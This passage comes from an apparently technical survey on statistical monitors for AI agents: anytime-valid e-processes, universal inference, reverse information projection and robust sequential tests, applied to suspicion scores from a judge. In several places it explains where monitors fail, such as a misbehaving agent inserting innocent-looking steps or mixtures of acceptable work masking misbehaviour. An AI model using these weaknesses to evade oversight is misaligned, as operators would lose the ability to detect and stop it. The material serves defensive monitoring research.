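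A likelihood ratio against routine work has an average multiplier of 1.12 when the agent does security work, and a ratio against security work has an average multiplier of 1.06 when the agent does routine work. Because both averages exceed 1, neither ratio is valid for both kinds of work.

Estimating from the agent's earlier scores which acceptable distribution it follows, and putting that estimate in the denominator, does not control false alarms, even in the two-level example. If the first 20 steps are clean, the best-fitting flag rate is zero, so the next flag has an infinite likelihood ratio and sets off the alarm by itself. Two thirds of acceptable agents with a 2% flag rate start with 20 clean steps, so at least two thirds of them would eventually cause a false alarm. A smoothed estimate avoids the infinite ratio, but the average multiplier can still exceed 1 whenever the estimate is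 wrong.

Wasserman, Ramdas and Balakrishnan (2019), in *Universal Inference*, fit the null to the same data that they test. In the sequential version of their method, the evidence after t steps is

Mₜ = [q₁(x₁) × q₂(x₂) × … × qₜ(xₜ)] / max [p(x₁) × p(x₂) × … × p(xₜ)],

where the maximum runs over every distribution p in the null. The designer chooses the alternative qᵢ before seeing score xᵢ, possibly by learning from earlier scores, but refits the denominator to the whole history at every step.

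The maximum likelihood over the null is at least as large as the likelihood under whichever member produced the scores. Mₜ is therefore never larger than the likelihood ratio against that member, which is a test martingale. This holds for every member of the null, so Mₜ is an e-process, and the threshold 1/α limits the probability of a false alarm to α.

If each run of the agent with two kinds of work contains only one kind, Mₜ is the smaller of the two likelihood ratios. It grows by 0.044 per step when the agent misbehaves, so the average wait is at least 69 steps.

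The false-alarm limit is guaranteed only if the denominator is at least as large as the true maximum. An optimiser that stops at a worse fit makes the denominator too small. Wasserman and colleagues point out that an upper bound on the maximum also works, so a designer can replace a hard maximisation with an easier one that gives such a bound. The method needs no assumptions about the shape or smoothness of the null. Zhou and colleagues use the method for a more adaptive version of their audit.

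This generality reduces power. Wasserman and colleagues first state the method for a fixed dataset, using one half to choose the alternative and the other half to compute the ratio. Their formulas imply that estimating the mean of normally distributed data to the same precision takes roughly three to four times as many observations with this method as with the standard likelihood ratio test. Strieder and Drton (2022), in *On the choice of the splitting ratio*, describe the threshold as potentially very conservative and look for the split that loses the least power. *On universal inference in Gaussian mixture models* (2024) also warns that competitive power "is not obvious". A monitor can at least avoid the split by using earlier scores to choose the alternative for later ones.

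*Universal inference for variance components* (2025) recovers some power by comparing the ratio with U/α instead of 1/α, where U is a random number between 0 and 1. The error limit still holds. A monitor could apply this lower threshold only once, at the end of a run, as e-valuator's randomized version does.

### The closest distribution in the null

A second construction uses one distribution to represent the whole null. The reverse information projection of an alternative q is the distribution p* in the null with the smallest divergence D(q‖p*). If the null is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its members, then q/p* has an average of at most 1 under every distribution in the null.

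To see why, take any other member p and move a small distance t from p* towards it. The mixture (1 − t)p* + tp is also in the null, so its divergence from q cannot be smaller than the minimum. At t = 0 the divergence changes at the rate

1 − Σ q(x) × p(x)/p*(x),

which therefore cannot be negative. The sum is then at most 1, and it is exactly the average of q/p* when the scores come from p.

In the example with three levels, the projection is a mixture of 53% routine and 47% security work, which produces 83.4% clean, 14.6% odd and 2% flagged steps. Dividing the misbehaving agent's probabilities by these gives a multiplier of 3 for a flag and 0.959 for each of the other two scores. Mixtures of acceptable work can reproduce the misbehaving agent's ratio of clean to odd steps, so this ratio no longer counts as evidence, and only flags do. The average wait is again at least 112 steps.

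Universal inference needed only 69 steps, but its guarantee covers a smaller null. It uses the smaller of the two likelihood ratios, which protects only runs that stay with one kind of work. If an acceptable agent alternates, spending about 43% of its steps on security work, both ratios drift upwards and a false alarm is certain in a long enough run. The projection's multipliers are valid at every step whichever kind of work the agent is doing, so the agent may switch in the middle of a run. A designer who expects mixed runs therefore has to use the projection and accept its longer wait.

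The projection may not exist, for instance if the null contains distributions ever closer to q but no closest one. Larsson, Ramdas and Ruf (2024), in *The numeraire e-variable and reverse information projection*, solve this by starting from the evidence. They define the numeraire as a positive e-value X* such that, for every other e-value X,

E_q[X/X*] ≤ 1,

where the average is over data from the alternative. The name comes from finance, where a numeraire portfolio is one that no other strategy beats on average in this sense. Larsson and colleagues prove that a numeraire exists for every null and every alternative, with no conditions at all. No other e-value has a higher expected logarithm under q, and that expected logarithm equals the smallest divergence from q to an extended version of the null. When the projection exists, X* is the ratio q/p*.

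The extended null can contain objects that are not probability distributions. In an example adapted from a coin toss in Larsson and colleagues, the null is a flag rate of at most one third and the alternative is a flag on every step. One valid multiplier is 2 for a flag and ½ for a clean step, and its running product passes 20 after five flags. The numeraire is 3 for a flag and 0 for a clean step, and its running product passes 20 after three. The corresponding p* assigns probability ⅓ to a flag and 0 to a clean step, so its probabilities add up to only ⅓.

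### Which construction is better

Saha and Ramdas note in their work on robust tests that the numeraire dominates universal inference for the same null, alternative and data. Larsson and colleagues conclude that universal inference is inadmissible, meaning that another valid method is never worse and sometimes better. When p* is itself in the null, the numeraire is never worse because universal inference divides by the likelihood of the null's best-fitting member, which is at least as large as that of p*.

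Suppose the null is a flag rate of at most 3% and the alternative is 6%. If a run of 100 steps contains six flags, the best-fitting null rate is 3%, so universal inference and the ratio against 3% both give evidence of 3.3. If the run contains two flags, the best-fitting null rate is 2%, and the evidence is 0.15 by universal inference and 0.18 by the ratio against 3%. Universal inference gives less evidence while flags are rare, but in this example the two methods agree once enough flags accumulate.

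However, it must refit the null to the whole run. If a designer applied it separately to each step and multiplied the results, the best-fitting rate for a clean step would be zero, so the multiplier for that step would be 0.94 instead of 0.969. The log evidence would then fall by an average of 0.017 per step, even for the misbehaving agent.

In practice, the choice between the best-fitting member and the projection often depends on computation. Wasserman and colleagues observe that many more models have software for finding the best-fitting member than for finding the projection. The simple proof that the projection is valid also requires a convex null.

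### When mixtures of acceptable behaviour imitate misbehaviour

Suppose routine work draws flags on 1% of steps, security work on 9%, and misbehaviour on 5%. The misbehaving agent's rate differs from both acceptable rates, but a single score cannot reveal the misbehaviour, because an even mixture of routine and security work also draws flags on 5% of steps. Any multiplier that averages at most 1 for each kind of work also averages at most 1 for the mixture, and therefore for the misbehaving agent.

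Larsson and colleagues show that, for a null with finitely many members, an e-value with a positive growth rate exists if and only if the alternative is not a mixture of those members. When the null is infinite, the alternative must also not be a limit of such mixtures. In one of their examples, the null contains every finite mixture of normal distributions, and the alternative is the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails. The Cauchy distribution is infinitely far from each of these mixtures in Kullback–Leibler divergence, but a sequence of them approaches it, so no e-value can gather evidence for it. A designer who lets acceptable scores follow any mixture of normal distributions may have written a null that no data can reject.

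A longer record can help detect misbehaviour if each acceptable run contains only one kind of work. Routine runs then have flags on 1% of steps and security runs on 9%, so a run with a steady 5% rate resembles neither. Universal inference uses the smaller of the likelihood ratios against 1% and 9%. Under misbehaviour, the logarithm of this smaller ratio grows by about 0.0115 per step, so it takes at least 261 steps on average to reach an alarm threshold of 20.

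A test supermartingale still cannot detect this agent. It must not rise on average at any step under either acceptable rate, so its average multiplier at a rate of 5% is at most 1 at every step, and its expected logarithm never increases. The e-process can detect the agent because it does not have to meet this condition at every step. *Testing exchangeability* (Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues, 2021) shows more generally that a test supermartingale for a null is also valid for the null's fork-convex hull, a much larger set that includes the distributions made by switching from one member of the null to another partway through the data. If the hull contains the alternative, a test supermartingale has no power.

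Exchangeability is an extreme case. For a judge with two scores, the exchangeable null includes independent flags at every rate r between 0 and 1. Suppose the monitor multiplies its evidence by x after a flag and by y after a clean step, choosing both from the scores so far. Validity requires

r × x + (1 − r) × y ≤ 1 for every r.

Letting r approach 1 gives x ≤ 1, and letting it approach 0 gives y ≤ 1, so the evidence cannot increase whatever the agent does.

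A useful e-process still exists. Suppose the alternative is that each score repeats the previous one with probability 90%, and the judge gives ten clean scores followed by ten flags. Under the alternative, this sequence has probability ½ × 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1, or 0.0075. Under the best-fitting independent rate, which is ½, it has probability (½)²⁰, or about one in a million. The e-process is the ratio of the two, about 7,900. Its false-alarm limit holds for independent flags and for every exchangeable sequence that can continue indefinitely, because such a sequence is a mixture of independent ones. *Testing exchangeability* uses the same denominator but averages the numerator over a range of alternatives, so the designer does not have to guess the 90%.

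The rank test described earlier avoids this obstacle by discarding information, so it can be a test martingale for exchangeability. Its evidence stays level on average given the earlier ranks, but not necessarily given the earlier scores themselves. Ville's inequality still limits its false alarms, but an operator who stops the run because of something in the raw scores can no longer treat the final evidence as an e-value.

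### A monitor for ranges of transition probabilities

In *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models*, published in October 2026, Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues monitor whether an environment still matches the model that engineers used to prove an agent safe. The model gives a range for the probability of each next state after every history. Under the null hypothesis, the real probabilities can vary from step to step and depend on the past in any way, as long as they always stay within these ranges.

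Their main example is an agent on a line of cells. According to the model, a move to the left or right succeeds with a probability between 65% and 85%, and otherwise the agent slips in the opposite direction. In reality a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%. When the agent tries to move right, the monitor can multiply its evidence by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a slip. The average multiplier is highest at a success rate of 85%, where it is

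0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995,

so the evidence is valid for the whole range. With the wind, it grows by 0.045 per step and reaches 20 after about 67 moves to the right. The projection does slightly better. The closest permitted distribution to 95% is 85%, which gives multipliers of 1.12 and 0.33 and an alarm after about 59 moves.

A high average multiplier is not enough for detection. The multipliers 1/0.85 and 0 are also valid and average 1.12 in the wind, but the first slip permanently reduces the evidence to zero.

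Kurečka and colleagues prove that, for this type of null, every valid monitor has a counterpart based on a test supermartingale that never raises its alarm later than the original. This is consistent with the result on exchangeability, because their null already lets the environment switch between any of the allowed probabilities at every step, and each set of allowed probabilities contains its own mixtures. The fork-convex hull therefore adds no distributions to the null.

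The wind is unknown, so the monitor has to learn which multipliers work. How long this takes depends on the information it uses. The table gives average detection times on a line of 13 cells, for an agent that tries to move left 90% of the time.

| Information used | Steps with the best fixed rule | Steps while learning |
|---|---|---|
| The real wind, known in advance | 130 | – |
| Positions of the cells | 175 | 350 |
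| Only the probabilities the model predicts | 650 | 1,200 |
| A separate estimate for each cell and move | – | 2,100 |

Separate estimates are slow because the monitor has to estimate the same wind again in every cell. With the wind, slips occur 5% of the time in one direction and 45% in the other. If the agent moves left and right equally often, the overall slip rate is 25%, exactly as the model predicts, so the monitor that uses only predicted probabilities cannot detect the wind.

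Kurečka and colleagues' own monitor averages the evidence from 300 rules, each of which weights the chosen information differently. They tested it in 925 cases across 23 environments, with 300 runs of up to 10,000 steps per case and α = 5%. The null was true in 148 of these cases, and the false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in all of them. A reference monitor that knew the real probabilities raised an alarm in 210,221 runs. Their monitor missed 5.0% of these, compared with 15.8% for one based on predicted probabilities and 21.5% for one with separate estimates. In grid environments, adding the cells' positions nearly doubled the number of detections.

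The guarantee assumes that the ranges contain the real probabilities after every possible history. Engineers often learn these ranges from data, and if the learned ranges are wrong with probability δ, the limit on the false-alarm probability rises from α to α + δ. The theory also requires a finite set of states. For a language-model agent, a designer could replace the states with categories of next action, but would then need a reliable range for each category in every situation. In the published setting, an alarm means that the environment differs from the model, which can happen even when the agent has done nothing wrong.

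### A monitor for learned safety certificates

A barrier certificate is a function B that gives every state of a system a non-negative number, and every unsafe state a number of at least 1. If B never rises on average from one step to the next, Ville's inequality limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state to at most B's initial value. Engineers increasingly train B as a neural network, which may not have this property in practice. In *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026) test whether the property still holds during deployment.

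Their null is that at every step, given the history, the expected next value of B is at most its current value. Write δ for the change in B at the next step. The multiplier is

1 + λδ,

where the monitor chooses λ ≥ 0 before it sees δ. Under the null, δ averages at most zero, so the multiplier averages at most 1. No likelihood appears in this argument, and it holds for every distribution with the right average. Since B cannot fall below zero, keeping λ at or below 1/B keeps the multiplier from becoming negative.

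If λ always equals 1/B, the evidence is the current value of B divided by its starting value, so it depends heavily on where the run starts. A run that begins at B = 0.01 sets off an alarm at B = 0.2, long before any unsafe state, but a run that begins at 0.2 has to reach 4. Cao and colleagues instead set λ from recent changes in B. λ is zero when B has mostly been falling, which leaves the evidence unchanged, and it grows when B has mostly been rising.

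They ran both versions from 1,000 starting states, with 1,000 runs from each and α = 5%. On one system with a valid certificate, the highest false-alarm rate from any starting state was 0.9% for the adaptive version and 4.8% for the direct one. On a second system with a valid certificate, neither version raised an alarm. They then tested two invalid certificates. With the adaptive version, more than 5% of runs raised an alarm from 82% and 79% of starting states, compared with 18% and 24% for the direct version. For the first invalid certificate, however, the direct version had the higher maximum alarm rate from any starting state, at 100% of runs compared with 92% for the adaptive version.

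Cao and colleagues also let the threshold change over an episode of K steps, setting it to a^(K−t)/α at step t. If a is above 1, the threshold starts high and falls to 1/α, which suppresses early alarms and keeps the false-alarm limit at α. If a is below 1, the threshold starts low and the limit rises to α × a^(1−K). They prove that any fixed threshold curve that drops below 1/α at even one step will give a false-alarm rate above α for some valid evidence process.

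The choice of threshold mattered when Cao and colleagues tested a simulated robot arm. A vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and instructions into movements, controlled the arm while the researchers rotated its commands or pushed its hand. Of 180 runs with such faults, 83 left the permitted workspace. Stopping the arm at the first alarm reduced this to 19 with the early-alarm threshold and 40 with the constant threshold. The researchers had set α to 10%, which is the false-alarm limit for the constant threshold, but their formula gives a limit of 27% for the early-alarm threshold. Some runs left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before the evidence could build up. Runs without a fault raised no alarms.

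An alarm is evidence against the certificate and does not predict an accident. On one of the systems with an invalid certificate, 47% of runs raised an alarm although none became unsafe, so an operator would have stopped those runs unnecessarily. An agent can also reach an unsafe state without an alarm if B does not rise on average along the way, or if the designer did not count that state as unsafe when defining B.

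The guarantee also assumes that B and the agent's policy stay fixed during an episode and that the monitor can observe the full state. It applies to each episode separately, because the evidence restarts at 1. Over 100 episodes, a 5% limit per episode allows up to five false alarms on average. Cao and colleagues suggest dividing α among the episodes if the operator wants one limit for all of them. For 100 episodes, this raises the threshold from 20 to 2,000, and a steady violation takes about two and a half times as long to detect.

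## Tests that tolerate a bounded departure from the model

A test of a composite null limits false alarms only for the distributions that the designer included in the null. Real scores may come from a slightly different distribution, for instance because the judge occasionally misreads a harmless command. A robust test enlarges each hypothesis to include every distribution within a chosen distance ε of it. The false-alarm limit then holds as long as the true distribution is within ε of the original null.

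### Two ways to bound the error

The statistician Peter Huber introduced this approach in 1965. Let P₀ be the distribution of scores that the designer assumes for an acceptable agent. Its ε-contamination neighbourhood contains every distribution of the form

Q = (1 − ε)P₀ + εH,

where H can be any distribution at all. Each score comes from P₀ with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise from an unknown source that may produce anything.

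The total variation ball of radius ε contains every distribution that gives each event a probability within ε of its probability under P₀. This set is larger than the ε-contamination set, where each score loses at most a share ε of its probability under P₀. In the ball, a score whose probability under P₀ is at most ε can have probability zero. If a score has probability 9.9% under P₀, 1% contamination leaves it with at least 9.8%, but in a ball of radius 1% it can fall to 8.9%.

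### Huber's least favourable pair

Huber's test needs only one distribution from each neighbourhood. Under the null, it is the one an adversary who controls the contamination would choose to cause false alarms. This adversary adds probability to the scores with the highest likelihood ratios. Each addition raises a score's null probability and so lowers its ratio, until all the affected scores have the same ratio, c″. Under the alternative, an adversary who wants to hide misbehaviour adds probability to the scores with the lowest ratios until these share a ratio, c′.

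The two resulting distributions, Q₀ and Q₁, form the least favourable pair. No other distribution in the null neighbourhood makes Huber's test reject more often than Q₀ does, and none in the alternative neighbourhood makes it accept more often than Q₁ does. Their likelihood ratio is the original ratio clipped between two constants:

q₁(x)/q₀(x) = max{c′, min{c″, p₁(x)/p₀(x)}}.

The constants follow from the requirement that the probabilities in Q₀ and in Q₁ each add up to 1. Writing L for the original ratio,

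(1 − ε) × [P₀(L < c″) + P₁(L ≥ c″)/c″] = 1,

(1 − ε) × [P₁(L > c′) + c′ × P₀(L ≤ c′)] = 1.

The upper constant prevents a single extreme score from triggering an alarm, and the lower one prevents a single very innocent-looking score from cancelling the accumulated evidence. The lower constant matters if a misbehaving agent can insert innocent-looking steps on purpose.

For a judge that rates each step as low, medium or high suspicion, setting ε = 1% turns the first equation into 0.99 × (0.999 + 0.1/c″) = 1, so c″ ≈ 9.01. The second becomes 0.99 × (0.4 + 0.9c′) = 1, so c′ ≈ 0.678.

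| Suspicion | P₀ | P₁ | Original ratio | Q₀ | Q₁ | Clipped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 60% | 0.667 | 89.1% | 60.4% | 0.678 |
| Medium | 9.9% | 30% | 3.03 | 9.8% | 29.7% | 3.03 |
| High | 0.1% | 10% | 100 | 1.1% | 9.9% | 9.01 |

In the original test, one "high" at the start of a run multiplies the evidence by 100, which is enough to pass the threshold of 20. After clipping, the same score raises the evidence only to 9, so another suspicious score is needed to pass the threshold.

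Under Q₀ the average multiplier is

0.891 × 0.678 + 0.098 × 3.03 + 0.011 × 9.01 = 0.604 + 0.297 + 0.099 = 1.

No other contamination gives a higher average multiplier, because the uncontaminated 99% always contributes 0.91 and the remaining 1% adds the most, 0.09, when every outlier is a "high". Without clipping, the same outliers would raise the average multiplier to 1.99 and the false-alarm rate to between 7% and 24%.

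### Adding a false-alarm limit to Huber's test

Huber's test stops at an upper or a lower boundary and has the best possible worst-case trade-off between the two errors. Saha and Ramdas point out that he did not explain how to set the boundaries for a chosen α. Their version drops the lower boundary, turns the clipped ratio into a test supermartingale and raises an alarm when it reaches 1/α. By Ville's inequality, the probability of a false alarm is then at most α.

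For the total variation ball, the clipped ratio needs a small correction first. A distribution in the ball may move 1% of probability from "low" to "high", which is slightly worse than anything contamination can do, and the average multiplier in the example becomes 1.0024. Saha and Ramdas therefore divide each clipped ratio by

E₀ + ε(c″ − c′),

where E₀ is the average clipped ratio under P₀. Moving a share ε of the probability cannot raise this average by more than ε times the gap between the largest and smallest ratios, so the corrected multiplier averages at most 1 throughout the ball. In the example the multipliers become 0.676, 3.02 and 8.99. A "high" followed at once by a "medium" brings the evidence to 27 and triggers an alarm.

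The argument covers one step at a time, so the contamination may change from step to step and depend on the history. The limit holds as long as the distribution of the next score, given that history, stays within ε of P₀.

The method also works for composite nulls. The designer takes the projection behind the numeraire e-value as the representative of the null, clips the ratio against it, and replaces the divisor E₀ with the highest average clipped ratio under any member of the null. For families with one parameter, such as a limit on the flag rate, the member closest to the alternative gives this maximum. In other cases, Saha and Ramdas suggest approximating the maximum on a grid of distributions by random sampling. If the grid misses the worst distribution, the divisor is too small and the guarantee no longer holds exactly. If the alternative is also composite, the monitor can estimate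 it from earlier scores with a method that resists outliers, such as the median.

Their simulations compare a normal distribution with mean 0 against one with mean 1, and draw the outliers from a Cauchy distribution centred at −1 with a scale of 10. About a quarter of the outliers exceed 10. An observation of 10 multiplies the ordinary likelihood ratio by e^9.5, or about 13,000, whereas clipping to allow for 1% contamination caps the multiplier at about 4.9. Under the contaminated null, the evidence from the robust tests did not grow, while the evidence from the ordinary tests fluctuated wildly. Under the alternative, the robust evidence grew steadily, and faster when ε was smaller.

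These results support the theory, but each curve is an average of only ten runs. Whenever the data contained outliers, the researchers gave the test the true value of ε, so the simulations don't show what happens when the designer underestimates it.

### What robustness costs in speed

Robustness slows detection even when the data contain no outliers. The table shows this for Saha and Ramdas's test on the three-level judge, with α = 5% and a misbehaving agent whose scores follow P₁ exactly.

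| ε | Multiplier for "low" | "Medium" | "High" | Growth rate | Average steps to an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 3.03 | 100 | 0.55 | at least 5.4 |
| 0.1% | 0.668 | 3.03 | 50 | 0.48 | at least 6.2 |
| 1% | 0.676 | 3.02 | 8.99 | 0.32 | at least 9.5 |
| 5% | 0.718 | 2.60 | 2.60 | 0.18 | at least 16 |
| 10% | 0.781 | 1.87 | 1.87 | 0.10 | at least 29 |

From 5% contamination onwards, the test no longer distinguishes "medium" from "high".

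Saha and Ramdas prove that the growth rate in the worst case falls short of the best possible one by at most

2ε log(c″/c′) + log(1 + 2ε(c″ − c′)).

For ε = 1% this is 0.21. The best possible worst-case rate is at most 0.31, so the theorem guarantees a rate of about 0.10. The test does much better, with a growth rate of 0.29 against the least detectable misbehaviour in the ball. They also give a simpler bound that depends on ε alone, but it approaches log 3 ≈ 1.1 as ε shrinks. That is twice the growth rate of the original test, so the bound guarantees nothing here. They separately prove a more useful result, that the growth rate returns to the ordinary one as ε goes to zero.

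ε must also be less than half the total variation distance between P₀ and P₁. Otherwise the two balls overlap, and some distributions count as both acceptable and unacceptable. For the three-level judge the distance is 30 percentage points, so ε must stay below 15%. At 15%, an agent with 75% "low" scores could belong to either hypothesis.

This limit is severe for judges that provide weak evidence. For the two-level judge with flag rates of 2% and 6%, the distance is 4 percentage points, so ε must be below 2%. With so few score levels, robustness adds little to a composite null. A ball of radius 1% around the 2% rate contains the flag rates from 1% to 3%, so protecting against departures within it is the same as testing the earlier null "at most 3%".

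Huber's optimality result concerned error probabilities, but a sequential test should also need few observations. Saha and Ramdas credit Quang (1985) with the corresponding result for sample size. Quang studied pairs of hypotheses that move closer together as the contamination shrinks. Under some regularity conditions, Wald's test with Huber's pair comes close to minimising the worst-case average sample size in that limit.

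### Adapting to easier cases

A test based on a least favourable pair is designed for the misbehaviour in the alternative that is hardest to detect, and it gains little when the actual misbehaviour is easier to detect. The 2026 test by Saha and Ramdas needs no fixed alternative. At each step, it estimates the distribution of scores from the earlier steps, with one added to the count of each possible score, and uses the best multipliers for that estimate. These multipliers are again a clipped ratio, with constants that keep the average multiplier at or below 1 for every distribution in the ball around P₀.

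They simulated scores with four levels, each with a probability of 25% under P₀, and ε = 5%. The least favourable pair for the chosen alternative gave multipliers of 1.07, 0.90, 1 and 1, so it ignored two of the levels completely. The data came from a distribution with probabilities of 37%, 8%, 30% and 25%, at the edge of that alternative. Over 10,000 runs, the average time to an alarm at α = 5% was:

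| Test | Average observations |
|---|---|
| Least favourable pair | 195.3 |
| Learns the alternative | 98.1 |
| Knows the true distribution | 52.7 |

Learning took about 45 observations, but the adaptive test still needed only half as many observations as the fixed pair. A second score is added for misbehaviour barely outside the ball. It identifies the group of levels whose combined frequency most exceeds its permitted maximum, then bets on that group during the next block of data. Averaging the two scores keeps the asymptotic speed guarantees of both and lowers the log evidence by at most log 2.

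A monitor for agents seldom has a reliable description of misbehaviour, so a test that needs no fixed alternative is attractive. But such a test treats every distribution outside the ball as unacceptable. If a new but harmless type of task changes the scores by more than ε, the test will eventually raise an alarm.

### Choosing ε for an agent

A deployed agent's scores are not enough to determine ε. Suppose "high" scores rise from 0.1% of steps to 2.1%, and the other scores become slightly rarer in proportion. These scores are consistent with an acceptable agent if ε = 2%, but they are evidence of misbehaviour if ε = 1%. Choosing ε therefore requires separate knowledge of how often the judge misscores acceptable work.

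Reviewed runs can provide some of this knowledge. If reviewers find no "high" score in 271 independent acceptable steps, they can rule out a rate above 1.1% with 95% confidence. This bound applies only to the kinds of work in the sample.

Moderately underestimating the distance from the model does less damage to a clipped test than to an ordinary one, because no score in a clipped test has a very large multiplier. If the real distance is ε + δ, the average multiplier is at most about 1 + δ(c″ − c′). In the example, if the designer allows for 1% of outliers but the real share is 2%, all of them "high", the false-alarm limit rises from 5% to about 9%.

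Overestimating ε makes the least favourable distributions so similar that nearly every multiplier is close to 1, and the detector stops working well under normal conditions. Fauß, Zoubir and Poor (2021) call this "over robustification" in *Minimax Robust Detection* and advise designers to treat a test statistic concentrated in this way as a warning.

Removing extreme values does not solve the problem either. Fauß and colleagues explain that the most harmful outliers in a test are observations that look like ordinary data from the other hypothesis. For an agent monitor, these would be acceptable steps that resemble misbehaviour, such as reading a password file during a requested security test.

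Outliers can cause false alarms even when their overall share is small, if they cluster. The same is true of flags under a limit on the flag rate. For example, if a harmless file with an alarming name draws two "high" scores in a row once every 200 steps, outliers make up only 1% of all steps, but a second "high" is almost certain after the first. Together the two scores multiply the evidence by 81, which is enough to set off an alarm at the start of a run. Fauß and colleagues note that a robust test can account for weak dependence within its neighbourhoods, but that strong dependence can make the neighbourhoods too large to be useful.

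### One decisive action

Some misbehaviour takes a single step. If a "high" score means that the agent has just sent credentials to an unknown server, the original test raises an alarm immediately, whereas the test with ε = 1% needs more evidence, which may come too late.

The delay occurs because, under ε-contamination, c″ can never exceed (1 − ε)/ε, whatever the score. For any ε above 1/21, or about 4.8%, this limit is below 20, so no single observation can raise the evidence from 1 to the threshold of 20. With the three-level judge, no single observation can do so once ε reaches about 0.4%.

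If acceptable agents receive a "high" on 1% of steps, waiting is correct, because the score is much weaker evidence than the original ratio suggests. But some actions have a reliable signature that almost never appears in acceptable work, and for these the assumption that any score may be an outlier is too pessimistic. A designer can remove such actions from the test and give them a separate rule that stops the agent at once. The false alarms from the two parts add up, so under a total limit of 5%, a rule that wrongly stops 1% of acceptable runs leaves 4% for the test, which raises its threshold from 20 to 25.

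### When every step changes

Contamination assumes that the model is right most of the time, but a new type of task may change every step a little. Suppose an acceptable agent moves to new work, and its "medium" scores rise from 9.9% to 19% of steps while its "high" scores stay at 0.1%. The clipped test for ε = 1% offers no protection against this shift, because it leaves the ratio for "medium" practically unchanged, at about 3. The average multiplier is 1.13, and the false-alarm rate is between 7% and 22%.

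The shift has a total variation distance of 9.1 percentage points. Raising ε to cover it restores the limit but increases the average wait for an alarm to at least 26 steps, because the larger ball also allows 9% of the steps to be "high". Most of this protection is wasted on outliers the designer does not expect.

A ball large enough to include all legitimate work may also include misbehaviour. In the earlier example with routine and security work, security work is 14 percentage points from routine work but misbehaviour is only 10 points away, so a ball around routine work cannot include security work without including misbehaviour. The designer then has to add security work to the null explicitly and use the tests for composite nulls.

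Fauß and Zoubir (2015) argue in *Old Bands, New Tracks* that the contamination model is too optimistic in assuming that most data follow the nominal distribution exactly, and too pessimistic in allowing the outliers to follow any distribution.

### Density bands

Their preferred alternative is the density band, which Kassam proposed in 1981. The designer sets a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each score:

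p′(x) ≤ p(x) ≤ p″(x).

A band is equivalent to contamination with restricted outliers. The lower limits fix the part of the distribution that must be present, and the upper limits restrict how much probability the outliers can add at each score.

For the three-level judge, a designer might allow "low" to vary between 80% and 95%, "medium" between 4% and 19%, and "high" between 0.05% and 0.2%. The worst acceptable agent then has 80.8% "low", 19% "medium" and 0.2% "high". Dividing P₁ by these probabilities gives multipliers of 0.743, 1.58 and 50. Their average is exactly 1 for this agent and at most 1 for every other agent in the band, since each has fewer "medium" scores, fewer "high" scores, or both.

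This test tolerates the shift in "medium" scores, but one "high" at the start of a run still sets off an alarm. If the misbehaving agent follows P₁, the average wait for an alarm is at least 8.6 steps. That is about a third of the wait with a total variation ball that covers the same shift, and slightly less than the wait with the 1% ball, which does not cover it.

The gain depends on the assumption that the rate of "high" scores never exceeds 0.2%, which the designer has to justify. Even if reviewers saw no "high" scores, they would need to check 1,497 independent acceptable steps to support that limit with 95% confidence. With many score levels, the designer needs a limit for each. Fauß and colleagues observe that estimating one radius from training data is usually easier than estimating a whole band.

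When both hypotheses have bands, the worst distribution in each depends on the other. Kassam's solution distinguished four cases and required checking up to six constants, and Fauß and Zoubir suspect this is one reason it has been neglected. They replaced it with an algorithm that adjusts the two distributions in turn until neither changes. The resulting test may clip large likelihood ratios, as Huber's does, or only reduce them, in which case a decisive score still counts for more than a weak one. It may also ignore some scores completely.

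### Divergence balls

Gül and Zoubir (2015), in *Minimax Robust Hypothesis Testing*, distinguish outliers from modelling errors and represent modelling errors with a ball in Kullback–Leibler divergence. For a single observation, their robust test does nearly the opposite of clipping, which limits extreme likelihood ratios. It gives no weight to ratios between two constants, one below 1 and one above, because a small modelling error could explain such weak evidence. It divides higher ratios by the upper constant and lower ratios by the lower one. If the upper constant were 2, a ratio of 100 would become 50 and remain decisive. They also prove that a single neighbourhood can include both modelling errors and outliers and still have an optimal robust test.

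This suits an agent whose scores all shift slightly, but the result does not carry over directly to a monitor that multiplies evidence. Fauß and colleagues explain that for these balls no single pair of distributions is least favourable for every threshold and number of observations. To keep the false-alarm limit, the designer would have to ensure separately that the multiplier has an expected value of at most 1 under every distribution in the null ball.

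One radius also has to cover every type of error. A divergence ball around P₀ just large enough to include the rise in "medium" scores to 19% has a radius of 0.038. The same ball lets "high" scores rise from 0.1% to 1.9%. This limit is much stricter than the 9% that the total variation ball allows, but far looser than the band.

### Wasserstein balls and small samples

Total variation distance ignores how far apart two scores are. If a judge has always given a certain harmless step a suspicion score of 0.10 and now gives it 0.15, the old and new distributions for that step have no score in common, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. The Wasserstein distance multiplies the amount of probability moved by how far it moves and takes the smallest total that turns one distribution into the other, which here is only 0.05.

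Xie, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets*, use the Wasserstein distance when only a few examples of each hypothesis are available. Two small samples of continuous scores usually share no values. If a designer treats such samples as P₀ and P₁, every likelihood ratio is zero or infinite, and Huber's construction gives no meaningful test. Xie and colleagues place a Wasserstein ball around each sample and find the least favourable pair by solving a convex optimisation problem over the observed values. They extend the test to values outside the samples by smoothing.

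In one of their examples, the null has a single observation at −2, the alternative has observations at 1 and 3, and both radii are 1. For a new value of 1, the robust test accepts the null with probability 40%, even though 1 is one of the alternative's observations. If that observation were at 2 instead, farther from the null, the test would accept the null with probability 20% for a new value of 2.

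Unlike the other neighbourhoods, this one has a rule for setting its size. Xie and colleagues derive a radius that shrinks like n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of measurements in each. Halving the radius takes twice as much data for a single score and about a thousand times as much for ten measurements per step. The rule accounts for a small sample, but not for tasks that change after the designer has collected it.

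A Wasserstein ball can also include gross outliers. A radius of 0.05 covers a shift of every score from 0.10 to 0.15, but it also covers a jump from 0.10 to 1 in about 5.6% of the scores. The method minimises the worst-case sum of the two error probabilities for one observation, and combines several observations by majority vote. It does not limit the probability of a false alarm over a run of unknown length, which a monitor needs to do.

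## Setting the threshold from examples of acceptable behaviour

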